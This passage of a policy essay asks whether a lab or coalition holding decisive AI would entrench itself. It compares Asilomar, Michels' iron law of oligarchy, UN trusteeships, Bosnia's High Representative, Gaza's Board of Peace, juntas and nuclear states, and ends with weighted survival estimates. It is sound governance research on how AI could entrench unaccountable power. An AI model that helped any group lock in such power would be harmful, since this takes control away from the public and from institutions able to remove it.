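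In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end a voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to restart most of the work under precautions that became stricter as the estimated danger rose. These included better sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The group advised against the most dangerous experiments altogether.

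The biologists controlled their own laboratories and strongly influenced each other's reputations, but much of their money came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based largely on the Asilomar proposals, and researchers who wanted its grants had to follow them. Congress considered making the rules law, but many biologists lobbied against this and no bill passed. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1979, after several years without a known accident of the kind people had feared. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

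The rules shrank as the evidence improved, which is the opposite of a growing remit. But the rules restricted the biologists themselves, so relaxing them gave the biologists more freedom. A custodian of decisive AI would be restricting other people, so it would gain no similar freedom by loosening its rules.

Critics have long complained about who wrote the Asilomar rules and what they left out. Senator Edward Kennedy said that the scientists had been making public policy in private. Journalists attended, but the public had no real part in the decisions. The organisers concentrated on laboratory accidents and set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. One defence is that a meeting of less than four days could not have settled everything, and that a wider agenda might have prevented agreement on safety. Even so, the omission of weapons looks serious in hindsight,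 because the Soviet Union was secretly beginning to use genetic engineering in its biological weapons programme.

The public could have taken part. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a panel of residents to study them. The panel's members were not specialists in the field, but after questioning experts for months they reached conclusions close to those of the NIH and recommended letting the work proceed with some extra safeguards.

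### Could experts become a lasting governing class?

In his farewell address of January 1961, President Eisenhower raised the opposite worry, that public policy might become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Herbert York, a physicist who had worked for Eisenhower, later said that the president had been thinking of Teller and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. Both were influential, but they depended on governments to pay for their projects, and the speech offered little evidence that such an elite already ruled. Eisenhower also warned that federal money might come to dominate the country's scholars, which is closer to what happened to Oppenheimer.

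In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels studied European socialist parties, especially the German Social Democrats, and asked why parties devoted to equality had such powerful and permanent leaders. He argued that a large organisation needs full-time officials, who learn skills that ordinary members lack and control the party's money, newspapers and information. Members come to depend on these officials, who begin to equate keeping their own positions with protecting the party. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy.

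His argument seems even stronger when applied to a custodian. The staff of an AI lab could know far more about their system than any outside board, and could decide what the board sees. They would probably train their own successors. Each new danger would make it look reckless to replace them with less experienced people. All of this could happen even if the staff had good intentions.

Good evidence supports the tendency toward oligarchy that Michels described, but it isn't a law. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an American printers' union in which two organised parties had competed for decades and leaders regularly lost elections. They attributed this partly to printers' strong social ties outside the union's official structure, and to the small gap in pay and status between leaders and members, which meant defeated leaders could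 return to printing without losing much. Michels was also writing about how leaders dominate their own members, and a group can be oligarchic inside without governing anyone else.

France's Corps des mines is a better example of experts with lasting power over public policy. This small corps of state engineers recruits many of its members from the top graduates of one elite school, the École Polytechnique. For generations they have held senior posts in ministries, the atomic energy agency and large energy companies, often succeeding one another. They influenced the nuclear programme, which the government greatly expanded in 1974 without a parliamentary vote and which came to supply most of the country's electricity. But politicians could still overrule them. President Mitterrand cancelled a planned nuclear plant at Plogoff in 1981, and a later government closed the Superphénix reactor. The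 engineers kept their influence partly because elected governments usually wanted what they offered.

### How closely does an AI lab resemble them?

| Feature | Atomic scientists | Asilomar biologists | Safety-focused AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of its power | Built the bomb with the army's money and factories | Developed the methods, often with public grants | Builds AI with investors' money and its own revenue |
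| Task | A wartime emergency | A pause, then standing safety rules | An emergency that may have no natural end |
| End date or condition | None that they could enforce | The pause lasted until the conference | Probably a condition that it judges itself |
| Who can remove it | The army, the president and later the commission | Funders and legislators | Boards and governments, while they can still enforce a decision |
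| Need for cooperation | Almost total | Grants, journals and colleagues | Staff, chips and electricity, for now |
| Organised enemies | Germany, then officials at home | Few | Rival labs and states, if it uses force |
| Cohesion and ideology | Shared alarm, but sharp disagreement | Shared professional interests | Often strong |
| Scope of its power | Secrets and advice | Their own experiments | A narrow mandate, with an AI that can do much more |

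An AI lab shares the scientists' expertise and sense of responsibility, and it may see the danger before most people do. Its staff may also repeat Szilard's reasoning and build something they fear because they expect a worse group to build it if they don't.

The main difference between the physicists and an AI company is ownership. Groves could make Szilard choose between his patents and his job because the army had the uranium, the factories and the bombs. An AI company owns its models, owns or rents the computers that run them, and has paying customers. Its leaders can refuse an official's request and still have a working business. The government is therefore less likely to displace an AI lab than it was to displace the physicists, at least if it respects the lab's property rights, which it might not do in an emergency.

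### Will governments take over the labs?

Politicians discussed public ownership of AI companies several times in 2026. In June, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). One proposal, which Anthropic stayed out of, would have OpenAI donate shares to a public wealth fund. Adam Thierer argued against both political control and public ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), Ackerman compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction and called for the state to take it from its current owners.

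The US government has left control of frontier AI with the companies, and the September accord relies on their voluntary commitments. Even the share proposals would not necessarily give officials control, because a minority shareholder can profit from a company without deciding which models it trains.

In April 1940 the American government let physicists censor themselves, but a little over two years later the army was running their project. Officials changed their minds as the bomb began to look feasible and the United States entered the war. A government that leaves AI to companies today might also act very differently if it believed one of them was about to have decisive AI.

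Displacing a lab would prevent it from entrenching itself, but whoever held the AI next might do the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government has a 50% chance of displacing a lab. The lab would entrench itself 60% of the time if left alone, and the government 40% of the time if it took over. The chance that the lab becomes entrenched is 30%, but the chance that either of them does is 50% (half of 60% plus half of 40%). If the government were as likely to entrench itself as the lab, displacement would not change the overall chance.

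The atomic scientists began lobbying for their law only after the army had the bomb. A lab that wanted its promises about giving up power to survive a government takeover would need to get them into law beforehand, while it still had something to bargain with. Otherwise, the promises might not bind the government.

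## Do trustees give back what they hold in trust?

A trustee has power over another person's affairs, must use it for that person's benefit, and must account to them for how it is used. Safety-focused AI developers often describe themselves in similar terms. OpenAI, for example, declared in its 2018 charter that its primary fiduciary duty (the kind of duty a trustee owes) is to humanity. After the two world wars, several governments ran territories as trustees. All of those arrangements have ended, but many lasted for decades. South Africa kept one territory for more than twenty years after the United Nations ended its right to govern it.

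### What makes a trust enforceable

Suppose a woman leaves a house to her two young nephews and names a friend as trustee until the younger one is 25. The friend can let the house, but he must spend the rent on the boys and keep accounts. If he moves in and pays nothing, the boys, or an adult acting for them, can take him to court. A judge can order him to pay the rent he owes and can replace him as trustee. Under English law, the nephews can end the trust as soon as both are adults, if they agree and nobody else has a share, even if the trustee thinks they are too immature to own a house.

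The friend has to behave because identifiable people have a reason to complain and a court can act. A charity for the poor of a city has no named beneficiaries, so a public official, usually the attorney general, can sue on behalf of the poor.

These protections are much weaker when the beneficiary is a whole people. In 1783 the politician Edmund Burke applied the idea of a trust to the East India Company, a private company that ruled large parts of India with its own army. He told the House of Commons that it is "of the very essence of every trust to be rendered accountable", and wanted the Company to answer to Parliament, which had chartered it. The Indians it governed had no say in the Company or Parliament. Parliament removed the Company from power in 1858, after a huge rebellion, but the British government then ruled India for another 89 years.

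### The eleven trust territories

After the First World War, the winners took over Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire. They governed these territories under mandates from the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, and reported to the League every year. After the Second World War, the UN created a similar system called trusteeship. The UN Charter made "self-government or independence" the goal but set no deadline.

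Most of the starting dates in this table come from the United Nations' *Operation of the Trusteeship System*, and the outcomes from its *Trust Territories that have achieved self-determination*.

| Territory | Trustee | Dates | Years (rounded) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Togoland | Britain | 1946–1957 | 10 | Became part of Ghana |
| Somaliland | Italy | 1950–1960 | 10 | Became part of Somalia |
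| French Togoland | France | 1946–1960 | 13 | Togo |
| French Cameroons | France | 1946–1960 | 13 | Cameroon |
| British Cameroons | Britain | 1946–1961 | 15 | North joined Nigeria, south joined Cameroon |
| Tanganyika | Britain | 1946–1961 | 15 | Independent, later part of Tanzania |
| Western Samoa | New Zealand | 1946–1962 | 15 | Samoa |
| Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium | 1946–1962 | 16 | Rwanda and Burundi |
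| Nauru | Australia, also for Britain and New Zealand | 1947–1968 | 20 | Nauru |
| New Guinea | Australia | 1946–1975 | 29 | Became part of Papua New Guinea |
| Pacific Islands | United States | 1947–1994 | 47 | Three states in free association with the United States, and one US commonwealth |

Only one of the eleven trusteeships (9%) lasted more than 30 years. But ten of the territories had previously been League mandates, according to New World Encyclopedia's *United Nations Trusteeship Council*. If we count from the start of those mandates in the early 1920s, ten of the eleven territories (91%) were held in trust for more than 30 years. The second figure seems more relevant to a custodian, because the same country stayed in charge of nine of the ten former mandates when the system changed, and a custodian could also restart the count by signing a new agreement.

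Each year a trustee's representative presented a report to the UN's Trusteeship Council and answered questions about it. The Council also read petitions from the inhabitants and sent missions to visit them. But it could only make recommendations, and it had no procedure for replacing a trustee. In a UN-supervised vote, most voters in British Togoland chose to join the neighbouring Gold Coast. Even then, the General Assembly resolution that ended the trusteeship, *The future of Togoland under British administration*, records Britain's agreement.

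The longest trusteeship, that of the Pacific Islands, also had the weakest supervision. The islands were a "strategic area", so the Security Council, where the United States has a veto, had the final say. The Americans tested nuclear weapons there, and some islanders petitioned the UN to stop the tests. According to the United Nations' *Article 76*, the Trusteeship Council responded by noting the American view that further tests were necessary for international peace and security. A custodian of decisive AI could answer almost any complaint by claiming the same necessity.

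Palau was the last of the islands to leave. Its constitution restricted nuclear weapons, and the United States wanted to be free to bring them in. An agreement that allowed this needed approval from three quarters of voters and repeatedly fell short. Palauans eventually lowered the threshold to a simple majority and approved the agreement in 1993, and the Security Council unanimously ended the trusteeship the next year.

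The United Nations' *International Trusteeship System* states that all eleven trust territories became independent or joined independent neighbours. This slightly overstates the outcome, because the Northern Mariana Islands, one part of the Pacific territory, became an American commonwealth. Voters in the British Cameroons could choose to join Nigeria or Cameroon, but not to form their own state.

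### South West Africa

South Africa conquered South West Africa, now Namibia, from Germany in 1915 and received a League mandate over it in 1920. When the League dissolved in 1946, South Africa refused to sign a trusteeship agreement and asked to annex the territory instead. The International Court of Justice advised in 1950 that South Africa still had to report to the UN, though it did not have to accept trusteeship. South Africa ignored the advice and extended apartheid to the territory.

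Only states can bring cases before that court, so the inhabitants could not sue. Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, sued in 1960. After nearly six years the judges split seven to seven, and the court's president used his casting vote to dismiss the case. The court ruled that the two countries had no legal right or interest of their own in how South Africa treated the inhabitants.

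The General Assembly terminated the mandate later in 1966, and in 1971 the court advised that South Africa was in Namibia illegally and had to leave. It stayed until 1990, as the United Nations' *Trust and Non-Self-Governing Territories (1945-1999)* shows. By 1988 it had been fighting Namibian guerrillas for more than two decades, and the war had spread to Angola, where Cuban troops fought against it. Sanctions and military spending were hurting its economy. In December 1988 South Africa accepted Namibian independence in a settlement under which the Cubans would also leave Angola.

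The law defines no trustee's overstay more clearly than South Africa's, yet this made little difference for more than twenty years. The rulings helped isolate the government, but it left when staying had become too expensive.

Other mandates also ended under pressure. France gave up Syria and Lebanon in 1946 after Britain intervened against its troops, and Britain left Palestine in 1948 during a war. Japan withdrew from the League in the 1930s but kept its mandated Pacific islands until American forces took them. Iraq is better evidence that trustees give back what they hold, since Britain ended its mandate there in 1932 with the League's approval, though it kept air bases.

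### Did supervision make trustees leave sooner?

The UN's list of territories allows a rough test of whether trusteeship brought earlier independence, because most trustees also had ordinary colonies nearby. Tanganyika, a trust territory, became independent in 1961, and its British-ruled neighbours Uganda and Kenya followed in 1962 and 1963. French Togoland became independent in 1960, as did neighbouring Dahomey and most of the rest of French Africa. Ruanda-Urundi became independent two years after the Belgian Congo. Australia gave up New Guinea, a trust territory, on the same day in 1975 as Papua, which was not one.

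On this evidence, trusteeship changed the date of independence by a year or two at most. The test may understate its effect, because a trust territory's progress could encourage the colonies around it. For example, people knew ten years ahead that Italian Somaliland would become independent in 1960, and this put pressure on Britain to release British Somaliland. But the main causes of independence must have affected colonies and trust territories alike. Two world wars had weakened the European powers, and independence movements made their empires costly to run.

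The UN's membership also changed. In 1960 alone, 17 countries joined, nearly all of them former colonies in Africa. The trustees had created a system of outside review when they and their allies dominated the organisation, and within fifteen years they were a minority in it. Review also gave opposition leaders a platform. Julius Nyerere argued Tanganyika's case before the Trusteeship Council in New York in 1955, and six years later he led the country to independence.

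If a custodian accepted an international reviewer, the reviewer might similarly become less friendly over time. This would be a good sign that the custodian could be removed, but the custodian might anticipate it and insist on a veto, as the United States did for the Pacific islands it held in trust.

### East Timor and Kosovo

Since the 1990s, international officials have governed several places after wars. When Indonesia withdrew from East Timor in 1999, leaving much of it in ruins, the Security Council gave a UN administrator full power to make laws and run the government. The first mandate was due to end on January 31, 2001. The Council extended it twice, and East Timor became independent on May 20, 2002, less than sixteen months after that date.

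A UN mission also took over in Kosovo in 1999. The Council set it up for an initial twelve months, after which it would continue unless the Council decided otherwise. Kosovo declared independence in 2008 and now mostly governs itself, but the mission was still there in 2025.

The difference is partly political, since Indonesia accepted East Timor's independence while Serbia and Russia reject Kosovo's. But the voting rules also matter. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have ended the administration of East Timor by vetoing an extension, whereas in Kosovo a permanent member can keep the mission going by vetoing its closure.

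### Bosnia's closing date

Among modern cases, Bosnia gives the most reason to worry about custodians. The Dayton agreement, which ended the country's war in 1995, created a High Representative to oversee the civilian side of the peace. *Mandate*, a page from the Office of the High Representative, lists mild original tasks, such as monitoring, coordinating and helping to resolve difficulties. In December 1997, at a meeting in Bonn, the governments behind the office asked the High Representative to dismiss officials who broke the agreement and to impose laws when Bosnian legislatures failed to pass them.

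These governments belong to the Peace Implementation Council (PIC). Forum of Federations (2025) describes the PIC as an informal group of 55 states and organisations and says the Dayton agreement does not mention it. High Representatives have issued almost 1,000 decisions since then. Banning (2014), in *The ‘Bonn Powers’ of the High Representative in Bosnia Herzegovina*, calls the legal basis for these powers a "figment". Whether or not the powers are legal, the High Representative's remit has plainly grown, and the people subject to the powers never voted for that growth.

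In June 2006 the PIC's executive body, the PIC Steering Board (2006), decided to prepare to close the office on June 30, 2007, subject to a review. After that review, in February 2007, the PIC Steering Board (2007) declined to confirm the closure and aimed for June 2008 instead, though Russia disagreed. In February 2008 the Board replaced the date with conditions, as Agence Europe's *International community no longer sets date but conditions for closure of Office* (2008) reported. OHR lists five objectives, including a settlement over state property, and two conditions, one of which is the Board's own positive assessment of the country, so the Board helps decide whether its own supervision is still needed.

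Bosnia has still not completed this "5+2" programme. The High Representative, Christian Schmidt, announced his resignation in May 2026. The *Statement of the Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council* (2026) names his American deputy, Louis Crishock, as acting High Representative from July 1 and gives July 14 as the target for choosing a successor. But Spahic's *Europe and US clash over name* (2026) reports that the United States wanted the Italian Antonio Zanardi Landi and most European governments would not agree. Crishock was still acting on December 2, when he called the new political term a chance to make progress on the programme (Dnevnik.ba, *Crishock*, 2026). The office remains open more than nineteen years after its first closing date.

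Eight people have held the post, and none clung to it. An institution can evidently become entrenched without an ambitious ruler if its supervisors always have a respectable reason to delay closing it. They have had such reasons in Bosnia, where the main parties have blocked many of the required reforms and some Serb leaders have threatened to secede. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that Russia and China want the office closed, while Western members of the Council have traditionally opposed any timetable that ignores the conditions. War has not returned, and nobody can be sure it would have stayed away without the office. Critics reply that Bosnian politicians have less reason to compromise when a foreigner may impose a solution.

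### A date and a condition in Gaza

The newest arrangement of this kind has both an end date and a test of readiness. On November 17, 2025, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2803 on Gaza by thirteen votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. The resolution authorises a temporary international force and a transitional administration, the Board of Peace, chaired by President Trump (Southey 2025, *The Security Council as Architect?*). Under the text that Middle East Eye published, the Board is to serve until the Palestinian Authority has "satisfactorily completed its reform program", but the resolution names no independent judge of whether the reforms are satisfactory.

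The UN Security Council (2025) also decided that the authorisation lasts until December 31, 2027, subject to further action by the Council. As in East Timor, the mandate lapses unless the Council renews it. This is a safeguard, but supervision is weaker than it was for the old trust territories. The Board must send the Council a written report every six months, and the Board of Peace (2026) delivered its first in May, but the Council has no equivalent of the Trusteeship Council's petitions and visiting missions. The Board's own charter, from January 2026, does not confine it to Gaza and lets the chairman designate his successor. Even if the mandate in Gaza ends on time, the Board could therefore expand its remit and its chairman could still choose who succeeds him.

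### Who decides when the ward is ready?

William Bain, a scholar of international relations, objects to trusteeship in principle. In *Between Anarchy and Society* (2003), he traces the idea from Burke's writing on India to Bosnia, Kosovo and East Timor. He argues that it treats adults like children, because someone else decides what is good for them and when they can look after themselves. A trustee who sincerely wants to help can always find another shortcoming to correct before giving up control.

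According to UN records, the administration of one trust territory justified its delay in appointing more local people to the legislature by saying that too few were competent. The administration had helped create this shortage by excluding its own employees. The Trusteeship Council pointed out the exclusion and asked the administration to reconsider.

Estimates of when territories would be ready for independence were also poor. A UN mission that visited Tanganyika in 1954 thought the territory could govern itself within 20 to 25 years. Britain objected that this was too fast, but it left after seven years. In 1960 the General Assembly declared that a lack of preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence.

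Defenders of trusteeship can reply that it works when the mandate has an end date and somebody else reviews it. Italian Somaliland was the only one of the eleven trust territories with a fixed date for independence from the start. In 1956 Italy warned that the new country would probably be unable to balance its budget after 1960 and would need four to five million dollars a year in aid. By the standard applied in Bosnia, this would have been a reason to postpone independence, but Italy left in July 1960, five months early.

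Somalia's elected government lasted nine years before a military coup, so handing over power on time did not guarantee a good result. East Timor has remained a democracy, though international troops had to return in 2006 after fighting broke out. Two cases can't prove that setting a date makes trustees leave, because trustees may accept a date only when they already want to leave. But they do show that trustees can keep to a date despite evidence that the territory isn't fully ready.

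A custodian could also argue that humanity isn't ready, in this case to be trusted with advanced AI, and it would have a better case than most colonial governments had. A new country that governs itself badly mostly harms its own people and can try again, but letting AI development restart too early could kill everyone. That risk justifies caution about when to restart, but it doesn't justify letting the custodian decide alone.

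### How closely does a custodian resemble a trustee?

| Feature | Country with a trust territory | Lab that says it acts for humanity | International body with a dated mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of its power | Usually conquest, followed by supervision | Built the AI | Delegated by states |
| Task | Preparing a people for self-government | An emergency that may have no natural end | The same emergency, with regular review |
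| End date or condition | A condition; a date in only one of eleven cases | Probably a condition that it judges itself | A date, which its members can extend |
| Who can remove it | Nobody, without its consent | Boards and governments, while they can still enforce a decision | Member states, if they can enforce a decision |
| Need for cooperation | Local officials, soldiers and taxpayers at home | Staff, chips and electricity, for now | Members' money, staff and chips |
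| Organised enemies | Independence movements, some of them armed | Rival labs and states, if it uses force | States that refuse to join |
| Cohesion and ideology | National interest and a belief in its civilising mission | Often strong | Mixed |
| Scope of its power | General rule over one territory | A narrow mandate, with an AI that can do much more | The same |

A lab that claims to act for humanity uses the language of a trust but lacks most of what makes a trust enforceable. A person can become a trustee of their own property by declaring it, but a court will normally enforce the declaration only if it can identify the beneficiaries. "Humanity" is far too vague to meet that test, and it includes people who are not yet born. Anthropic's trustees can elect directors, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware can act if OpenAI's foundation neglects its charitable purpose. But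 a farmer in Bangladesh, who is as much a part of humanity as a voter in California, has no way to demand accounts from either company or to dismiss its leaders.

The lab also has nobody to hand its power to. The people of Togoland or Samoa could form a government and take over, but humanity has no government, so a lab would have to choose a recipient itself.

An international body with a mandate that has an end date would fit the trustee model much better. States could negotiate in advance who reviews the body and who takes over from it. If the mandate lapses unless members renew it, no single state should be able to veto renewal. Otherwise, a government that wanted to restart its own dangerous project could shut the body down.

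Member states would also need a way to make the custodian stop once its mandate lapsed. The UN administration in East Timor depended on member states for money and soldiers, so it could not have governed for long without their approval. A custodian with decisive AI could keep using it after the mandate ran out unless member states controlled something it needed, such as the data centres.

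## How far does the prediction change with the precedent chosen?

A military regime has about a 1.5% chance of still being in power after thirty years, if it fails at the usual rate. A state that built its own nuclear weapons has about a 90% chance of still having them after thirty years. The choice of precedent therefore largely determines a thirty-year forecast for a custodian. After ten years, the lowest and highest figures are 25% and 93%, a smaller range that still covers most of what people disagree about.

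For most of the precedents, the records only allow us to compare whether the holders still had their power after ten and thirty years. This comparison ignores how they kept it. A central bank whose parliament is content with it counts the same as a party that has shot its opponents, so the percentages have to be read alongside the four measures of entrenchment.

### From failure rates to survival rates

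A regime with a 13% chance of falling each year has an 87% chance of surviving each year. Its chance of lasting ten years is therefore 0.87¹⁰, or about 25%, and its chance of lasting thirty years is 0.87³⁰, or about 1.5%.

The same calculation can convert a survival share into an annual failure rate. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* reports that 71% of revolutionary autocracies and 19% of others lasted thirty years. If the failure rate is constant, the thirtieth root of each share is the fraction that survives each year. This is about 0.989 for revolutionary autocracies and 0.946 for the others, so 1.1% and 5.4% fail each year. At these rates, 89% of the revolutionary regimes and 57% of the others would last ten years.

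A direct count gives the same rate for the revolutionary regimes. By December 2026, the 18 in the main analysis had spent a combined 800 years or so in power and nine had fallen, which is 1.1% a year. Average lifetimes are less reliable. Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II* gives an average of nearly 40 years, which would imply that 2.5% of regimes fall each year and only 47% last thirty years. This average seems to treat regimes still in power in 2015 as if they had ended then, since the 18 regimes average 39 years when counted that way. China's Communists, for example, would be counted as ruling for 66 years, although they have now ruled for 77.

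Nuclear states raise the same difficulty, because North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006 and so has not yet had thirty years to keep or give up its weapons. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which Levitsky and Way use for their survival curves. It counts each case only for the years in which its failure could have been observed. South Africa gave up its bombs roughly a decade after making the first one. The calculation still includes all ten states that built weapons at that point, so the estimated share that keep them falls to 90%. No state has given up its weapons after holding them for longer, so the estimate is still 90% at thirty years.

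The share of trusteeships that lasted thirty years depends on the starting date. It is 9% counting from their agreements with the United Nations, but 91% if time under the earlier League mandates is included. The higher figure has a selection problem because it leaves out mandates that had ended by 1946. Adding Iraq, Palestine, South West Africa, and Syria and Lebanon (a single mandate) gives 15 territories, of which 11 (73%) stayed under outside rule for more than thirty years.

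Fourteen of the 15 stayed under it for at least ten years. The exception is Somaliland. The United Nations dates Italy's agreement to December 2, 1950, and Italy left five months before the tenth anniversary. One United Nations list dates Tanganyika's independence to 1961 and another to 1963, but neither date changes the count.

At Garriga's rate of about 0.8% a year for reductions in central bank independence, a bank has a 92% chance of going ten years without a reduction and a 78% chance of going thirty.

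With so few cases, one different outcome can change a rate by five or ten percentage points. Freitas-Groff had even less data when estimating how often a threatening invention would cause human extinction, which has never happened. He used a correction that amounts to adding half a success and half a failure to the count. It turns nine nuclear states out of ten into 9.5 out of 11, or 86%, and one trusteeship out of eleven into 1.5 out of 12, or 12.5%.

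The bracketed ranges in the table are 95% intervals for the smaller classes. They assume the cases are independent, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is greater.

| Precedent | Cases | Power kept after 10 years | After 30 years | Overstay | Removability | Self-succession | Remit growth | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary parties | 20 regimes | 80% | 65% (43–82%) | Few set a date; the Bolsheviks ignored their condition | Very low | Usual | General rule from the start | Good on survival, poor on promises |
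| Military juntas | Military regimes among 280 autocracies | 25% | 1.5% | Common; often twice as long as promised | Mostly by other officers | Common; half of 32 juntas since 1989 did not withdraw | General rule from the start | Good on survival, but leaves out caretaker juntas |
| Central banks | 192 countries | 92% | 78% | Rare; most have no end date | High where legislatures are free | Slight | Large | Good on law, weaker on practice |
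| Nuclear states | 10 builders | 90% | 90% (60–98%) | Disarmament still unfinished after 50 years | None from outside | Varies by country | Modest | Complete list, but very short |
| Scientific elites | No usable list | No figure | No figure | The Asilomar pause ended as planned | High | Strong in France's Corps des mines | Shrank after Asilomar | Individual cases only |
| Trusteeships | 15 mandates and trusts | 93% | 73% (48–89%) | Common | Low | The same state usually stayed in charge | General rule from the start; grew in Bosnia | Complete list, but the starting date is disputable |

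The figures for revolutionary parties include the governments of Finland and Hungary, which together lasted less than seven months. Lachapelle and colleagues also identify several borderline classifications and rerun their statistical analysis with different combinations of them. North Korea, South Yemen and Zimbabwe might belong in the class, Rwanda might not, and Algeria's 1992 coup might count as the end of its regime. Across all combinations, with or without Finland and Hungary, the simple count gives a thirty-year survival rate between 55% and 75%. The choice of which revolutions to include therefore changes the prediction much less than the choice between revolutions and juntas.

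### Where a steady rate misleads

Revolutionary regimes fall at an average rate of 1.1% a year, but the rate changes with age. Four of the 20 fell within about five years, or more than 4% a year. Only three of the other 16 fell in the next 25 years, or about 0.8% a year. None has fallen between its 25th and 45th years, but four fell later. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* gives a reason to expect more trouble in old regimes, because leaders held together mainly by patronage are more likely to desert in a crisis. On this pattern, a custodian that survived its first few years would be harder to remove than the average rate suggests.

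The evidence for juntas is less clear. If they fell at a steady 13% a year, half would be gone within five years, but Geddes and colleagues find a median of eight years for military and personalist regimes combined. Perhaps personalist regimes last longer, or perhaps weak juntas fall early and the survivors are sturdier. A steady rate that matched the eight-year median would be 8.3% a year, which leaves 42% in power after ten years and 7% after thirty. Using this rate instead of 13% changes the ten-year forecast considerably but the thirty-year forecast only a little.

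An annual rate works least well for trusteeships. Eight of the eleven ended between 1957 and 1962, whether the trustee had arrived in the 1920s or in 1950. The calendar year predicted departure far better than the length of the trustee's stay, and no custodian can know in advance whether it will face such a period.

We have no reliable figure for scientific elites, because nobody has a list of expert groups that tried to govern a technology, and the groups that failed early probably left few records. Any percentage based on the atomic scientists, Asilomar and one corps of French engineers would be invented. We also have no good figure for how often people who sincerely promise to give up power actually give it up, which is what we most want to know.

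### Two weighted estimates

One possible custodian is a lab that builds decisive AI and stops its rivals without asking anyone's permission. Another is a coalition that holds decisive AI under a law or treaty, with a mandate that its members can end.

Each precedent's score for resemblance to a custodian is the number of checklist features that match, counting a partial match as half. Scientific elites are excluded because they have no survival rate.

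Nuclear states match the lab best, scoring 6 out of 8. Like the lab, they built their own power, set no date for giving it up, have organised enemies and answer to nobody outside. The other four features match partly. Revolutionary parties get 5, with full marks for being cohesive, having enemies and having nobody who can remove them, but nothing for how they got their power. Juntas get 4.5, mainly because they respond to an emergency and depend on other people's cooperation. Trustees also get 4.5, because they usually stay until they meet a vague condition and nobody can dismiss them. Central banks get only 2, all from partial matches.

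Central banks score highest for the coalition, at 5.5. The coalition and central banks both receive their power by delegation, need other institutions to carry out their decisions, and have someone above them who can change the rules. Trustees score 3.5, with partial matches on everything except removability. Juntas score 3, and revolutionary parties and nuclear states score 2 each.

The table applies these scores to two outcomes. The first is that the custodian still has its power after thirty years. The second, which is closer to entrenchment, is that it still has its power and no outsider can lawfully and practically take it away. Central banks score 0% on the second outcome because legislatures can revoke their independence. This is slightly generous to them, because the European Central Bank's treaty is hard to change. The other figures stay the same because those holders mostly answered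 to no outsider while they held power.

| Precedent | Score for the lab | Score for the coalition | Still has the power after 30 years | Still has it, beyond outsiders' reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary parties | 5 | 2 | 65% | 65% |
| Military juntas | 4.5 | 3 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Central banks | 2 | 5.5 | 78% | 0% |
| Nuclear states | 6 | 2 | 90% | 90% |
| Trusteeships | 4.5 | 3.5 | 73% | 73% |
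| **Estimate for the lab** | | | **62%** | **55%** |
| **Estimate for the coalition** | | | **62%** | **36%** |

For entrenchment beyond outsiders' reach, the estimate is about 55% for the lab, calculated as (5 × 65 + 4.5 × 1.5 + 2 × 0 + 6 × 90 + 4.5 × 73) ÷ 22. For the coalition it is about 36%, calculated as (2 × 65 + 3 × 1.5 + 5.5 × 0 + 2 × 90 + 3.5 × 73) ÷ 16.

Central banks keep their independence nearly as reliably as nuclear states keep their bombs. Survival alone therefore can't show whether a body lasts because nobody wants to abolish it or because nobody is able to. The two precedents differ only when the outcome also includes whether the body can be removed.

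These estimates are illustrations, not forecasts, and another scorer could reasonably change any of the scores by a point. The lower estimate for the coalition is also partly circular, because being removable is both one of its similarities to a central bank and part of the outcome. If the coalition's members couldn't actually end the mandate, its scores should be much closer to the lab's.

### What changes the estimates most

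The next table recalculates the chance of entrenchment beyond outsiders' reach after one change at a time.

| Change | Lab | Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 36% |
| Weight all five precedents equally | 46% | 46% |
| Leave out revolutionary parties | 51% | 31% |
| Leave out juntas | 68% | 44% |
| Leave out central banks | 60% | 54% |
| Leave out nuclear states | 41% | 28% |
| Leave out trusteeships | 50% | 25% |
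| Count trusteeships from their UN agreements (9% instead of 73%) | 41% | 22% |
| Count an army's weapons instead of its government (100% instead of 1.5%) | 75% | 54% |

The lab's estimate depends most on the weight given to juntas, followed closely by the weight given to nuclear states. Juntas have the lowest survival rate of the five precedents and nuclear states have the highest. There is a good case that both resemble a lab, which makes it hard to give a firm estimate. The coalition's estimate depends most on the weight given to central banks, and removing them raises it by 19 points.

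Many arguments about custodians focus on revolutionary parties, but leaving them out lowers either estimate by less than five points, because their survival rate is close to the average of the other precedents. Whether a lab is like the Bolsheviks therefore affects one of the less important weights.

Weighting by similarity moves each estimate by only about nine or ten points from the equal-weight figure of 46%. Changing what we count within a single precedent moves the lab's estimate further. If we date trusteeships from the UN agreements, the lab's chance of entrenchment falls to 41%. If we count a junta as holding power for as long as the army stays armed, the chance rises to 75%, since armies that return to barracks almost never disarm.

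### A government, an office or an arsenal

Some of the spread comes from real differences between the groups. Lachapelle and colleagues measured revolutionary regimes and other autocracies in the same way. They found that the revolutionary regimes failed at only about 35% of the others' rate, even after adding Finland and Hungary and adjusting for income, growth, population and oil. The choice of definition is unlikely to explain this gap away.

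The contrast between juntas and nuclear states depends much more on definitions. Soldiers who leave government count as having lost power even though they keep their weapons. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its ruling party was recorded as a fallen revolutionary regime, but its main nuclear arsenal counts as having survived because it passed to Russia.

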